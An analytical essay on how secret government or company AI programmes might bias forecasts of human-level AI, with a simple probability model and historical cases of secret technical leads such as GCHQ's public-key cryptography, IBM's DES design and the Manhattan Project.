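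A second study came closer to measuring what intelligence reports add. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, had five analysts make their own forecasts, read intelligence reports on the same questions and then forecast again. Mandel calculated that the analysts' average Brier score improved from 0.194 before reading to 0.150 afterwards, compared with 0.188 for the ICPM. The reports may have helped, but the analysts had also considered newer information by then, and Mandel doesn't test whether the improvement could be due to chance.

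### From geopolitics to AI

These results carry over poorly to secret AI systems. Open sources were evidently enough to answer most of the tournament's questions, so secret information could add little. Many geopolitical questions also depend on decisions that nobody has made yet, so there may be no secret to find. But when an AI system is kept secret, it already exists, and anyone who knows about it knows the answer to a question about when such a system will exist.

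An average score can hide the value of such knowledge. Suppose outsiders give a 10% chance that a certain system exists, and cleared forecasters know it does. The outsiders score 0.81 and the cleared forecasters score 0. Averaged over 139 questions, the difference is less than 0.006, far smaller than the gap of 0.08 between the Good Judgment Project's best method and the ICPM. Classified information could be useless for almost every question and decisive for the one that matters, and it would hardly change the result of Goldstein's comparison.

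Technical knowledge may also matter more in AI. Technicalities and colleagues suggest that expertise could bring significant returns in machine learning, though they are only 40% confident that forecasting efforts should shift towards machine learning professionals. A security clearance doesn't give anyone access to a company's unreleased models, and people tend to trust information more because it is secret. An analyst who has seen one impressive classified project might overestimate how far ahead it is.

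### What a cleared panel on AI would need

A panel would need AI engineers with access to the main classified programmes, and ideally company staff who know about unreleased models. The members would also need permission to use what they know. Few people would qualify, and prediction markets work badly with few traders, which is a reason to ask the panel for probabilities instead.

The organisers would have to test the panel on questions that resolve within months, such as whether a given programme will pass an internal test by June. A cleared referee could score the answers in secret. To find out how much access helps, the organisers could give the same questions to equally skilled people without clearances and use the same method to combine the answers within each group. Mandel recommends trials of this general kind for intelligence forecasting, testing each possible cause of a difference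 separately. Good scores on short-term questions would be better evidence that the panel could forecast HLMI than clearances alone, though they wouldn't prove it.

Someone would also have to want the results. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that analysts had cited the ICPM in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports in total. The National Intelligence Council took over the market and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a mature system wasn't their job, and funding ended in 2020. In 25 interviews with national security professionals, 60% cited bureaucratic politics as an obstacle and 56% cited decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities. Friedman and Zeckhauser also noted in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that US intelligence agencies didn't systematically assess the accuracy of their estimates.

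Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes a British government website where civil servants, intelligence professionals, diplomats and academics forecast geopolitical events anonymously. Anonymity lets junior staff disagree with senior ones, which would also be useful on an AI panel.

Publishing a cleared panel's forecast would be much harder than producing it. If the panel's median date for HLMI were 2029 and the median in public surveys were 2042, the difference would reveal that the government knew something survey respondents didn't. Officials could delay the figure, make it less precise or keep it secret, but each option would make it less useful to outsiders, and respondents to public surveys would still lack the same information.

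## How far a secret lead would shift a timeline

How far off a survey's date would be because of secret work depends mainly on the probability that a hidden programme is ahead and the length of its lead in years. Outsiders can only guess at both numbers, but a simple model shows how much different guesses would change a forecast.

### A programme with a fixed lead

Let F(t) be the survey's probability that a capability will be public within t years. AI Impacts asks respondents about feasibility, so using its forecast as F(t) assumes that they picture a public event.

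Now suppose that, with probability p, a secret programme is exactly L years ahead of public work. Whatever the public will see in year t + L then already exists in year t, so the chance that the capability exists by year t is F(t + L). With probability 1 − p there is no such programme, and the chance is just F(t). Weighting the two cases gives

G(t) = (1 − p)F(t) + pF(t + L)

where G(t) is the probability that the capability exists anywhere by year t, in public or in secret.

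To see how far the median moves, suppose that F is nearly a straight line around its 50% point and climbs by f each year. Then F(t + L) is about F(t) + fL, and

G(t) ≈ F(t) + pfL

If a line climbs by f per year, raising it by pfL makes it reach any given height pL years sooner. So a probability p of a secret lead of L years moves the median earlier by roughly pL years. For example, a 5% chance of a three-year lead moves it earlier by about 0.15 years, or eight weeks.

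The rule can be checked on a curve that isn't straight. Suppose the chance of public success is the same every year, about 4.5%, as long as nobody has succeeded yet. The median is then 15 years away, which is about how far off AI Impacts' latest date of 2042 was in late 2026. The formula is

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/15)

The chance of public success within three years is 12.9%. If there is a 5% chance that a secret programme is three years ahead, the chance that the capability already exists is 5% of 12.9%, or about 0.6%. The table gives results for this and other guesses.

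| Chance of a secret programme (p) | Lead (L) | Median moves earlier by | Chance that the capability exists within two years | Chance that it exists already |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0 | 8.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 3 years | 0.14 years | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 10 years | 0.4 years | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.6 years | 11.2% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 3 years | 1.4 years | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 10 years | 4.4 years | 25.7% | 18.5% |

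The shifts are a little smaller than p × L because this curve flattens as it rises, so each further year along it adds less probability. The 2023 AI Impacts forecast flattens even more. According to Adamczewski's reanalysis, it takes 16 years to climb from 20% to 50% (2031 to 2047) and another 63 years to reach 80%. For that forecast, p × L should work well enough for a lead of a few years, but it would overstate the effect of a long one.

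A small p also limits the shift, however long the lead. If there were a 5% chance that someone had already built the system, the median in the illustrative case would move by only 1.1 years, because the other 95% of the forecast would stay the same.

These shifts are small compared with the surveys' other uncertainties. The HLMI date in the 2023 survey was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. A secret programme with a 50% chance of existing would need a lead of about 50 years to move the illustrative median that far. Adamczewski's preferred analysis of the 2023 answers gives a median of 2073 instead of 2047, mainly because he combines the task and occupation questions and takes the median respondent rather than the average. These choices probably matter more than secret laboratories for getting a better median date.

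A secret lead matters more for the near-term probabilities. A 0.6% chance that HLMI already exists is small, but the survey's curve starts at zero, which excludes the possibility. A government preparing for the next two years would care a great deal whether the chance of HLMI was 9% or 26%.

### An independent programme of equal speed

Anyone who treats the lead as fixed is assuming that the secret programme follows the same path as public work, only earlier. If a problem delays public researchers by five years, it must also delay the secret team by five years. That might be roughly true of a programme that uses the same methods with more money, but a team with different ideas could avoid the delay, or could fail at something public researchers manage to do.

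So suppose instead that, with probability p, a secret programme exists and has the same chance of success by each date as public work, but that its luck is entirely its own. The capability fails to exist by year t only if both efforts have failed:

G(t) = 1 − [1 − F(t)][1 − pF(t)] = F(t) + pF(t)[1 − F(t)]

When F(t) is 50%, a p of 5% adds 1.25 percentage points. The illustrative curve rises by about 2.3 points a year there, so the median moves about half a year earlier. That is nearly four times the effect of a 5% chance of a three-year lead. This programme has no head start, but it still moves the median because either attempt may succeed early.

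The near-term comparison is reversed. The two-year probability rises only to 9.2%, and the chance that the capability already exists stays at zero, because both efforts start from the same place today. So the nature of the hidden programme determines whether secrecy matters more for the median or for the next couple of years.

Assuming that the secret programme would move as fast as public research is generous. If its yearly chance of success were only half as high, the median would move by about 0.3 years. Treating the two efforts as completely independent is also generous, since the secret team can read the public literature and would often get stuck on the same problems. But there might be several secret programmes, and four of them, each with a 5% chance of existing and independent of the rest, would together move the median by about two years.

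### Where p and L could come from

No survey supplies either number. The nearest published figure to p comes from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which reports a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Participants assumed that, by the end of 2035, someone in the United States builds the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. On average, they gave a 34% chance that the US government would lead the project, meaning that it would decide when development starts and stops and then acquire the finished model. Their uncertainty was wide, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%.

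The participants also gave, on average, a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control such a project, if there was one. Multiplying the two averages gives about a 16% chance that a military or intelligence project gets there first.

Using 16%, let alone 34%, as p would be a mistake, because the workshop asked who would finish first and p is the probability that a hidden programme is ahead. A government can run a project openly, and the participants weren't asked about secrecy or the length of any lead. They thought the most likely arrangement was a consortium of several laboratories (14%), which would be hard to hide, and gave only 4% to a project that stays inside one government laboratory from start to finish. The question also left out every other country. *The US Government's Role* cites a Metaculus forecast of 13% for a government project developing "transformative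 AI", so even the narrower question of who leads is far from settled.

The workshop discussion also casts doubt on using the same p for every year. Four participants argued that the system might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had started a project. If they are right, a government programme is less likely to be ahead in futures where AI arrives soon, and a constant p overstates the effect on the next few years. It may understate the effect later, once a government has had time to hire staff and build computing capacity.

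In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability about three to nine months after it first exists, which gives a rough value of L for companies. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for longer, for fear of public backlash, competitors and being shut down.

For an ordinary company delay, p is close to 100% because leading companies test their models before announcing them. A capability then exists three to nine months before it becomes public. That shift is larger than the eight weeks from a 5% chance of a three-year lead, which suggests that routine company secrecy affects the median more than a speculative government programme does. The government programme would matter more only if p or L were much larger. Earlier secret technologies offer some values for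 L, though none of them was AI.

### Does secrecy always make surveys too late?

In the fixed-lead model, secret work always makes the true date earlier than the survey's, because the secret programme can only help. But the model assumes that the programme doesn't affect public work. A large programme probably would, so the true date may not be earlier.

A secret programme would need staff and chips that public projects might otherwise use. One workshop participant suggested that the US government could ban AGI research at private companies and hire their researchers. Another thought that a company with a government contract could recruit talent from its rivals. Either move would slow public work. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a programme that is three years ahead and also sets public work back by two years. The median existence date still moves earlier by 0.14 years, but the median public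 date moves later by about 0.1 years. A survey that ignored this possibility would give too late a date for when the capability exists and too early a date for when the public hears of it.

The programme may also never get ahead. People in compartmentalised work see only their own part of a project, so they can repeat each other's mistakes, and few outsiders can check the results. A military project might have to exclude foreign nationals, which one participant said could be a substantial disadvantage because the leading companies employ many of them. Four participants said government laboratories are far behind industry in computing capacity and especially in talent.

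A secret programme that is behind doesn't bring forward the date when the AI first exists. If it takes people and chips away from the leaders, it delays both that date and the public one. With a 20% chance of a programme that stays behind but delays public work by two years, both medians move later by about 0.4 years, and the survey's estimate is too early for either date. I think this refutes the claim that secrecy always makes survey estimates too late, though it doesn't show that such cases are usual.

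Kokotajlo argues that AGI lets research proceed with fewer humans than other recent secret projects needed. Compartmentalisation may therefore become less of a handicap, since keeping human colleagues apart slows research less when AI systems do most of the work. Secrecy is thus a fairly good reason to expect slower progress at a conventional government laboratory today, but a weaker one at a company that has already automated much of its research.

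Leaks bring the public date forward. SemiAnalysis argues that once a leading company deploys a new kind of model, its rivals work out the key advances and copy them. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That lag is for models that companies had released. Rivals can't query a system inside a classified facility, so an advance there would have to spread through spies, loose talk or people changing jobs, which would probably take longer than four months.

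The effect of a leak also depends on who receives it. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out about an American AGI project even if the American public doesn't. That could speed up another secret programme and bring the existence date forward, while survey respondents still see nothing. He once thought that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder, but he now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. If so, a rumour that a secret system works would make little difference unless it came with technical details.

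The table assumes a survey whose respondents ignore secret work.

| What the secret programme does | First existence date | Public date | The survey's date is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets ahead and leaves public work alone | Earlier | Unchanged | Too late for existence |
| Gets ahead and takes staff and chips from public work | Earlier | Later | Too late for existence, too early for the public date |
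| Stays behind and takes staff and chips from public work | Later | Later | Too early for both |
| Gets ahead and leaks useful details to public researchers | Earlier | Earlier | Too late for both |

Some survey respondents may already allow for secret work. If a fraction s of them do so correctly and the rest don't allow for it at all, the average forecast needs only 1 − s of the correction. For example, if half of them correctly allow for a 5% chance of a three-year lead, the remaining shift is about 0.075 years, or just under four weeks. An analyst who applied the whole correction would count part of it twice. If respondents overestimate how far ahead secret programmes are, their dates will be too early.

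Some evidence suggests that researchers can take state work into account when prompted. In *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom asked people at an Oxford conference what type of organisation would first develop human-level machine intelligence. The answers for industry, academia and the military or government didn't differ significantly. With only 35 replies, the poll could easily have missed a real difference, and Sandberg and Bostrom call it informal and of limited reliability. One participant said that government and military AI draws on industry and academia, which is a reason to doubt that a state programme would be fully independent of public work.

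The conference poll's question about dates came before its question about organisations, so the answers don't show whether people had the military in mind when they named a year. Another early survey, from the AGI-09 conference, doesn't show this either. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, respondents were asked how likely a negative social impact would be if the US military built the first AGI, not how likely the military was to build it.

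The wording of the AI Impacts survey may also allow for a small secret lead. Grace and colleagues count an individual task as feasible once a leading laboratory could build a system to do it within a year, so a respondent who took this literally would give a date up to a year before any such system existed, public or secret. For these tasks, that date might already be earlier than the date when a secret programme with a lead of a few months had a working system.

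Surveys probably give somewhat late dates for when an AI capability first exists, because companies routinely have capabilities before they announce them. A large correction would be justified only if a hidden programme were both likely and well ahead of public work. Such a programme could make the date of public release earlier or later.

### Trend lines have the same gap

Forecasters sometimes extend a measured trend instead of using surveys. This avoids the sampling problem, but someone still has to measure the systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers "public frontier AI models", and METR says it may not have measurements for some time after a model's release. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Plotting these horizons against release dates shows the trend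 for publicly available models.

Suppose the horizon of released models doubles every D months, and each model exists g months before its release. The best model in existence then has a horizon 2^(g/D) times as long as the trend line shows. If D is six months, the horizon is 1.4 times as long when g is three months and 2.8 times as long when g is nine months.

A constant gap of g months between finishing a model and releasing it moves the whole line g months earlier, just as a certain secret lead moves a survey's curve. It doesn't change the doubling time. A growing gap also makes progress look slower than it is. If the gap grows from three months to nine over two years, models released 24 months apart were finished 18 months apart, so four doublings that seemed to take six months each took four and a half.

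The relevant gap here ends when a model is released, which can be well after it is announced. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition but wouldn't be released for months. Forecasters could have allowed for this capability because it was publicly known, but a chart of released models would still have shown it months late.

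Grace and colleagues included a form of trend extrapolation in their survey by asking respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extending those rates of progress gave a median of 19 years to human level, against 24 years from the direct question about HLMI. The two results are fairly close, but their agreement isn't independent evidence against a secret lead, because respondents based both answers on the same public work.

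A given lead matters more for forecasters who expect AI very soon, because it is more likely to mean that the capability already exists. Suppose the median is three years away instead of 15, still with a constant yearly chance. A 5% chance of a three-year lead moves the median by only 0.11 years, slightly less than before. But public work now has a 50% chance of success within three years, so the chance that the capability already exists is 2.5%, about four times the chance with a 15-year median.

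## Secret leads in earlier technologies

Older secret technologies show how long a secret lead can last, because anyone can now compare when a discovery was made in secret with when outsiders made it. They are much less useful for estimating how often such leads occur.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to send each other coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces struggled to manage the vast number of keys they needed. Public-key cryptography avoids this problem. The recipient gives everyone one key, which locks messages, and keeps secret a second key, which unlocks them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed this publicly in June 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described a practical system, now called RSA, in April 1977. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes that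 Diffie and Hellman didn't know that staff at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency, had already had the idea.

James Ellis's own account of the work, *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, traces the idea to a 1944 Bell Telephone report. The report described a phone line on which the listener adds noise to drown out the speaker, then subtracts it. Eavesdroppers hear only noise, and the speaker needs no key. Ellis wondered in bed whether ordinary encryption could also work this way, and within a few minutes he proved that it could in principle. His proof relied on look-up tables far too large to build.

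His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version in 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender turns a message, written as a number M, into

C = Mᴺ (mod N)

which is the remainder after dividing Mᴺ by N. With P = 3 and Q = 5, for example, N is 15, and the message 2 becomes 8, because 2¹⁵ is 32,768 and leaves a remainder of 8. Anyone can do this step. Undoing it takes P and Q, and with large primes an eavesdropper who knows only N can't find them in any reasonable time. RSA is the same method with a free choice of exponent.

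GCHQ's lead varied by step. Ellis's internal report of January 1970 came almost six and a half years before Diffie and Hellman's first paper, and Cocks's report of 20 November 1973 came about three years and four months before RSA. A third colleague, Malcolm Williamson, also found Diffie–Hellman key exchange and wrote it up in August 1976, only three months before Diffie and Hellman published it. Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier, but Williamson's lead was at most about two years and ten months, because the idea came after another scheme of his from January 1974.

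In October 1977 Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented an encryption system that, according to Ellis, nobody at GCHQ or elsewhere in the closed community had anticipated. It was built on the knapsack problem (finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total), and such systems turned out to be weak.

The public learned of all this in December 1997, when GCHQ began to put the papers online. By then people had been using the technology for two decades. GCHQ kept the secret for almost 28 years, but its lead lasted between a few months and six and a half years, and only the lead matters for a timeline. If someone had asked academic cryptographers in 1975 when a practical public-key system would exist, any future date they gave would have been wrong.

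The claim rests on GCHQ's own documents, but the people with most reason to dispute it haven't. Diffie accepts that GCHQ invented the idea in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, and Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, reports that experts believe it. (GCHQ's American counterpart, the National Security Agency or NSA, confuses the details. Its tribute, the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, credits Ellis with the 1973 system. Ellis credits Cocks, and he was there.)

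### A cipher built to resist an unpublished attack

IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974 with technical advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. The cipher was public from the start, but IBM kept secret the reasons for its design, including the design of its S-boxes, the central tables that each turn six bits into four.

Those reasons would have given away a method of attack, differential cryptanalysis. The attacker takes two messages that differ in a known way and follows the difference through the cipher. DES mixes in its secret key with an operation called XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If a and b are bits from the two messages and c is the unknown key bit, then

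(a ⊕ c) ⊕ (b ⊕ c) = a ⊕ b

Because the key cancels out, the attacker can trace the difference without knowing the key. Each S-box produces some differences more often than others, and with enough pairs of messages the attacker can use these patterns to recover the key.

*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) lists the rules that IBM used to prevent this. One rule allows at most eight of the 32 pairs of S-box inputs with a given difference to produce the same output difference. A pattern that involves *n* S-boxes therefore has a probability of at most about (1/4)ⁿ, and other rules force *n* to be large. When outsiders found the best attack on the full cipher, it needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted by the target's own machine.

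The rules that IBM kept hidden made the cipher stronger. Outsiders had noticed that IBM was hiding something, but many of them suspected a trap door, a deliberate weakness that would let the NSA read messages.

Academic researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis gradually. Bert den Boer used some of its ideas in 1988. In July 1990, Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* showed that it could break a version of DES with eight rounds, rather than the full sixteen, in minutes on a personal computer. Coppersmith says that IBM's team knew the technique by 1974, which makes the lead about 16 years, or 14 if den Boer's partial version counts.

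Don Coppersmith helped to design DES and admits to strong opinions about it, so his word alone would be weaker evidence that its designers already knew about differential cryptanalysis. But the S-boxes support his account. They had been in print since the 1970s, and they resist the attack much better than random tables would, as an encyclopedia article in the digital library SolarSPELL points out. Coppersmith had also privately told Biham and Shamir, who rediscovered the attack, shortly before their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* went to its publisher.

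It isn't clear when the NSA learned of the method. Coppersmith writes that IBM kept quiet after discussions with the agency, which feared that the United States would lose its advantage over other countries in cryptography if the method were disclosed. If the NSA already knew the method when IBM found it, the agency's own lead was longer than 16 years.

### The atomic bomb

Nuclear fission was public knowledge in early 1939, and physicists everywhere could see that it might lead to a bomb. After the war began, papers on fission stopped appearing. Soviet scientists noticed the gap in the journals and correctly concluded that the research had become secret. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the weapon, achieved a chain reaction in December 1942 and tested a bomb on 16 July 1945. The United States destroyed Hiroshima with another on 6 August. President Truman announced that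 the Hiroshima bomb had over two thousand times the blast power of the largest bomb previously used.

To most people the atomic bomb was a sudden jump. A forecaster who had plotted the power of each year's biggest known bomb would have had no hint of it. The finished weapon stayed secret for only three weeks, but steps towards it were hidden for longer, such as the chain reaction, which the public learned about two years and eight months late.

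These are delays before an announcement, and they are hard to convert into a lead over public work because no public work was left to compare with. The Soviet Union, the next country to test a bomb, did so in August 1949, four years after the first American test, with help from spies inside the American project. The Soviet programme was also secret, so four years is at best a rough estimate of the United States' lead over its nearest rival.

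### Secrecy without a lead: the NSA's quantum computers

A large quantum computer could factorise the numbers that protect RSA messages, so physicists had long wondered whether the NSA was secretly close to building one. In January 2014 the Washington Post published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that partly answered this question. *NSA Seeks to Build Quantum Computer* (2014), TRANSCEND Media Service's reprint of the Post's article, describes the quantum work as one part of a $79.7 million research programme. The agency seemed to regard itself as level with laboratories sponsored by the European Union and the Swiss government.

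The NSA's goal for the 2013 fiscal year was to gain complete control of two semiconductor qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, according to the budget documents in The Washington Post's *Excerpts from the "black budget"* (2014). A machine able to break codes would need hundreds or thousands more. A university group in Innsbruck had entangled 14 qubits of a different type in 2010 (Cartwright, *NSA keys into quantum computing*, 2014). In silicon, though, open laboratories had shown control of only one qubit at a time, so if the NSA met its goal using silicon, it may have been slightly ahead on that one approach.

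Much of the NSA's quantum research was never very secret. KPBS's *The NSA's Quantum Code-Breaking Research Is No Secret* (2014) quotes Christopher Monroe, a physicist who had worked with the agency, as saying that it was "all in the open". The NSA (2011) classification guide for quantum research gives practical reasons for this openness. It describes open programmes as the most effective way to do the basic work and as a major source of new ideas and trained people.

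The guide also set thresholds above which research became classified, such as a detailed design for 51 or more qubits or a working high-quality device with at least 21. The second threshold was 50% higher than the number of qubits the Innsbruck group had entangled. The agency had prepared to keep a lead secret, but as far as the documents show, it had no such lead.

The leak doesn't rule out a separate project that Snowden never saw. The NSA's guide doesn't cover large-scale development programmes, and it classifies both the existence and the non-existence of such a programme as top secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell from an official refusal to comment whether one exists. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, thought it improbable that the agency could be far ahead without anyone knowing.

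### What the dates give for the length of a lead

| Technology | First reached in secret | Public by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6.4 years |
| RSA-type encryption | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | January 1974 to August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to 2.8 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |
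| Nuclear chain reaction | December 1942 | August 1945 | 2.7 years, ended by an announcement |
| Atomic bomb | 16 July 1945 | 6 August 1945 | 3 weeks, ended by an announcement |
| Quantum computer able to break codes | Not reached, as far as the leaked documents show | Not reached by early 2014 | No known lead |

In the fixed-lead model with a median 15 years away, a 5% chance of a lead like Cocks's moves the median about two months earlier, and the same chance of a lead like IBM's moves it about seven months earlier.

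One person who used to work in cryptography estimates that the NSA is 20 to 30 years ahead of public research. No dated case here supports that figure, but the table can't include leads that outsiders haven't yet closed, because those have no date of public discovery.

### How often the US government controls an innovation

Knowing how often governments reach important technologies first would help in judging how likely a hidden programme is. The closest evidence comes from an exploratory study of whether the US government will control the first AGI. It uses 27.5 cases from 1886 to 2023, which Bill Anderson-Samways had collected. He looked for technologies that might resemble AGI in one of three ways: they had many uses across the economy, a serious scientific field had set out to build them, or they had both civilian and military applications. The cases range from the automobile to the first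 synthetic bacterial genome.

The government counts as in control if it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology first succeeded. Some technologies had several developers, so a case can count as a fraction (the electronic computer scores 0.33). The total is 7.7 of the 27.5, or 28%.

| Cases | Number | Under US government control |
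|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 19% |
| Cost of a billion dollars or more | 8 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 24% |

The costs are scaled to the size of today's economy. The Manhattan Project cost nearly $2 billion, or about 0.3% of US output in 1943–45.

AGI will probably be expensive, so the study also counts each billion-dollar case three times, which raises the overall rate to 31%. A separate calculation gives 30% if the next ten years bring a cold war with China and 20% if they are peaceful. The author presents these figures as illustrations, not forecasts, and warns that the sample is small and omits obvious candidates such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The list is also inconsistent about which stage of a technology counts as its invention.

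The differences between the groups may be due to chance. If the cases are independent, the 16-point gap between war and peace is about one standard error, a difference that chance alone would often produce. The gap between expensive and cheap technologies is even weaker evidence. Reclassifying one of the eight expensive cases would move that group's rate by 12.5 points.

One critic also disputed the labels, objecting that the list shows no government control over the decoding of the human genome, a project that the government started, directed and largely paid for. The critic added that the aeroplane scores zero because the Wright brothers worked privately, and that by the same standard AI would already count as a private invention, since the inventors of neural networks had little government involvement. The author replied that the labels should be roughly right on average.

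Even perfect labels wouldn't give the probability of a secret lead, and neither did the forecasters' workshop. For example, the list labels the first synthetic virus as fully government-controlled, but its makers described it openly in a scientific journal in 2002. A secret lead can also arise without US government control, as at GCHQ, or inside a company, as at IBM.

To estimate the rate of secret leads from the rate of control, someone would have to count how many of the controlled cases were both hidden and ahead of public work. If a quarter were, the 30% would fall to 7.5%. The quarter is hypothetical, because nobody seems to have done the count.

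### Does the pattern carry over to AI?

The argument from history is that governments have secretly been years ahead in earlier technologies, so they may well be years ahead in AI. This argument depends on several assumptions, some better supported than others.

These cases don't show that secret leads are common, because people remember the successful secrets. Ellis writes that cryptographers normally reveal old work only in the interests of historical accuracy, once secrecy has no further benefit, and GCHQ had an impressive achievement to report. An agency that spent ten years getting nowhere has little reason to open its files. The NSA's modest quantum results became public only through a leak. Leads that are still worth protecting are also missing from the record. The sample is therefore biased in both directions, and three famous leads and one non-lead don't establish a rate of 75%.

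The historical cases also reflect where experts worked. In the early 1970s, professional cryptographers normally worked in closed communities, and academic interest grew only after Diffie and Hellman's paper. AI is nearly the reverse. More than 20,000 people published at six leading venues in a single year, and the strongest engineering teams are at private companies. GCHQ's leads seem to fit the idea that a secret advantage shrinks as outsiders enter the field. GCHQ was over six years ahead on the concept of public-key cryptography, about three years ahead on the first working system, less than that on key exchange, and not ahead at all on the knapsack scheme.

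DES is an exception. Academics studied the cipher for 13 years after it became a standard before they published the attack that IBM's team (Coppersmith names ten members) had known all along. Evidently, even many capable outsiders won't necessarily find a particular idea quickly. This is the best historical evidence for taking the possibility of a long secret lead in AI seriously, though it concerns a single technique and not a whole technology.

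The cost of AI development is a clearer objection to the analogy. Ellis's idea took him a few minutes and Cocks needed only some number theory, whereas a frontier AI model needs a large staff and a great many chips. Epoch AI has estimated that the hardware for GPT-4, a model from 2023, cost about $780 million. A government agency could find a better training method and keep it secret for years, much as IBM did with differential cryptanalysis. But to build a working system with it before anyone else, the agency would also have to match the companies' computing power. A long secret lead is therefore more plausible for an idea in AI than for an actual system.

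The Manhattan Project was enormous and stayed secret, which shows that a government can hide a huge project during a major war. But wartime censorship helped, physicists had stopped publishing, and no private company was trying to sell the same product. The project is much weaker evidence that a government could hide similar work in peacetime while several companies publicly race for the same goal.

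A secret programme can still read everything that outsiders publish without publishing its own work, so it should rarely fall behind on published ideas. This advantage was greater when the best outside research appeared in journals. When leading companies keep their methods secret, a government laboratory has to rediscover them, hire people who know them, or get them from the companies.

### When to expect a long lead

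A long secret lead is most likely when few outsiders are working on the problem, a small team can solve it without conspicuous equipment, and disclosure would destroy most of the solution's value. A code-breaking method, for example, is worth less once the other side knows about it. A company's AI model earns money only if customers can use it, so companies have a strong reason to release what they have, usually within months. Those releases also give rivals something to copy.

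Using a secret technology can also expose it. A public standard included IBM's defense for 13 years without revealing the attack, because a cipher that resists an unknown attack looks like any other good cipher. The first use of the atomic bomb, however, revealed that it existed. An AI system that sorted satellite images for one agency might stay hidden as easily as IBM's knowledge of the attack did, but one that did the work of thousands of people across an economy probably couldn't.

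On most of these counts, a government that started from scratch in 2026 would have poor prospects of gaining a long lead in AI. A government that took over a leading AI company would have better prospects. The Manhattan Project got much of its advantage by recruiting scientists who had been doing open research, which strengthened the secret work and weakened public research. Taking over a leading AI company would similarly give a state a lead from the first day, which would last until the remaining companies caught up.

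## Undisclosed AI in governments and companies in 2026

In 2026 the US government bought from most of the leading AI companies. As far as outsiders can tell, it hasn't taken over any of them. Someone who suspects a government of having secret AI could mean any of three things, only one of which is a secret lead in general AI.

| What a government might have | Known example | Would it be a secret lead in general AI? |
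|---|---|---|
| A frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time) that the state built itself | None | Yes, if it were ahead of the companies' models |
| A company's model, adapted for secret work or trained on secret data | Claude for Government, a version of Anthropic's public model | Normally no, because its general ability comes from the company |
| A narrow military system | Lohem, an Israeli system for planning strikes | No |

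Israel's armed forces prefer to develop such narrow systems themselves. According to Ynetnews' *Not tanks or jets*, Lohem managed the planning of recent strategic strikes without depending entirely on civilian cloud services. Lohem may plan strikes far better than anything a civilian could buy, but a forecaster would learn almost nothing from that about when machines will do every task better than people.

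The US National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, uses AI to direct the satellites and combine their data. It has also built its own cluster of AI chips, but Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* describes the cluster as a place to test models. Testing takes much less computing power than training a frontier model from scratch.

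Undisclosed government and company work can overlap. If a company trained a new and much larger model inside a government facility and released nothing like it, the government would have a secret frontier model that it hadn't built itself.

### Company models on classified networks

Most public evidence about AI on classified US networks concerns models that companies built. In February, Reuters' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks, sources say* reported that Anthropic was the only AI company available in classified settings, through third parties. Most of the custom tools that companies were building for the military ran only on unclassified networks. Anthropic's Claude was still the only frontier model on the Defense Department's classified systems in early March, according to AFP's *Anthropic takes Trump administration to court over Pentagon row* (2026). (The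 Trump administration calls it the Department of War.)

By then Anthropic and the defence department were in court. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms from hostile countries.

The Pentagon then turned to other suppliers. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle. Amazon and Microsoft had already worked with the military in classified settings for years, so it isn't clear how much the new deals changed for them.

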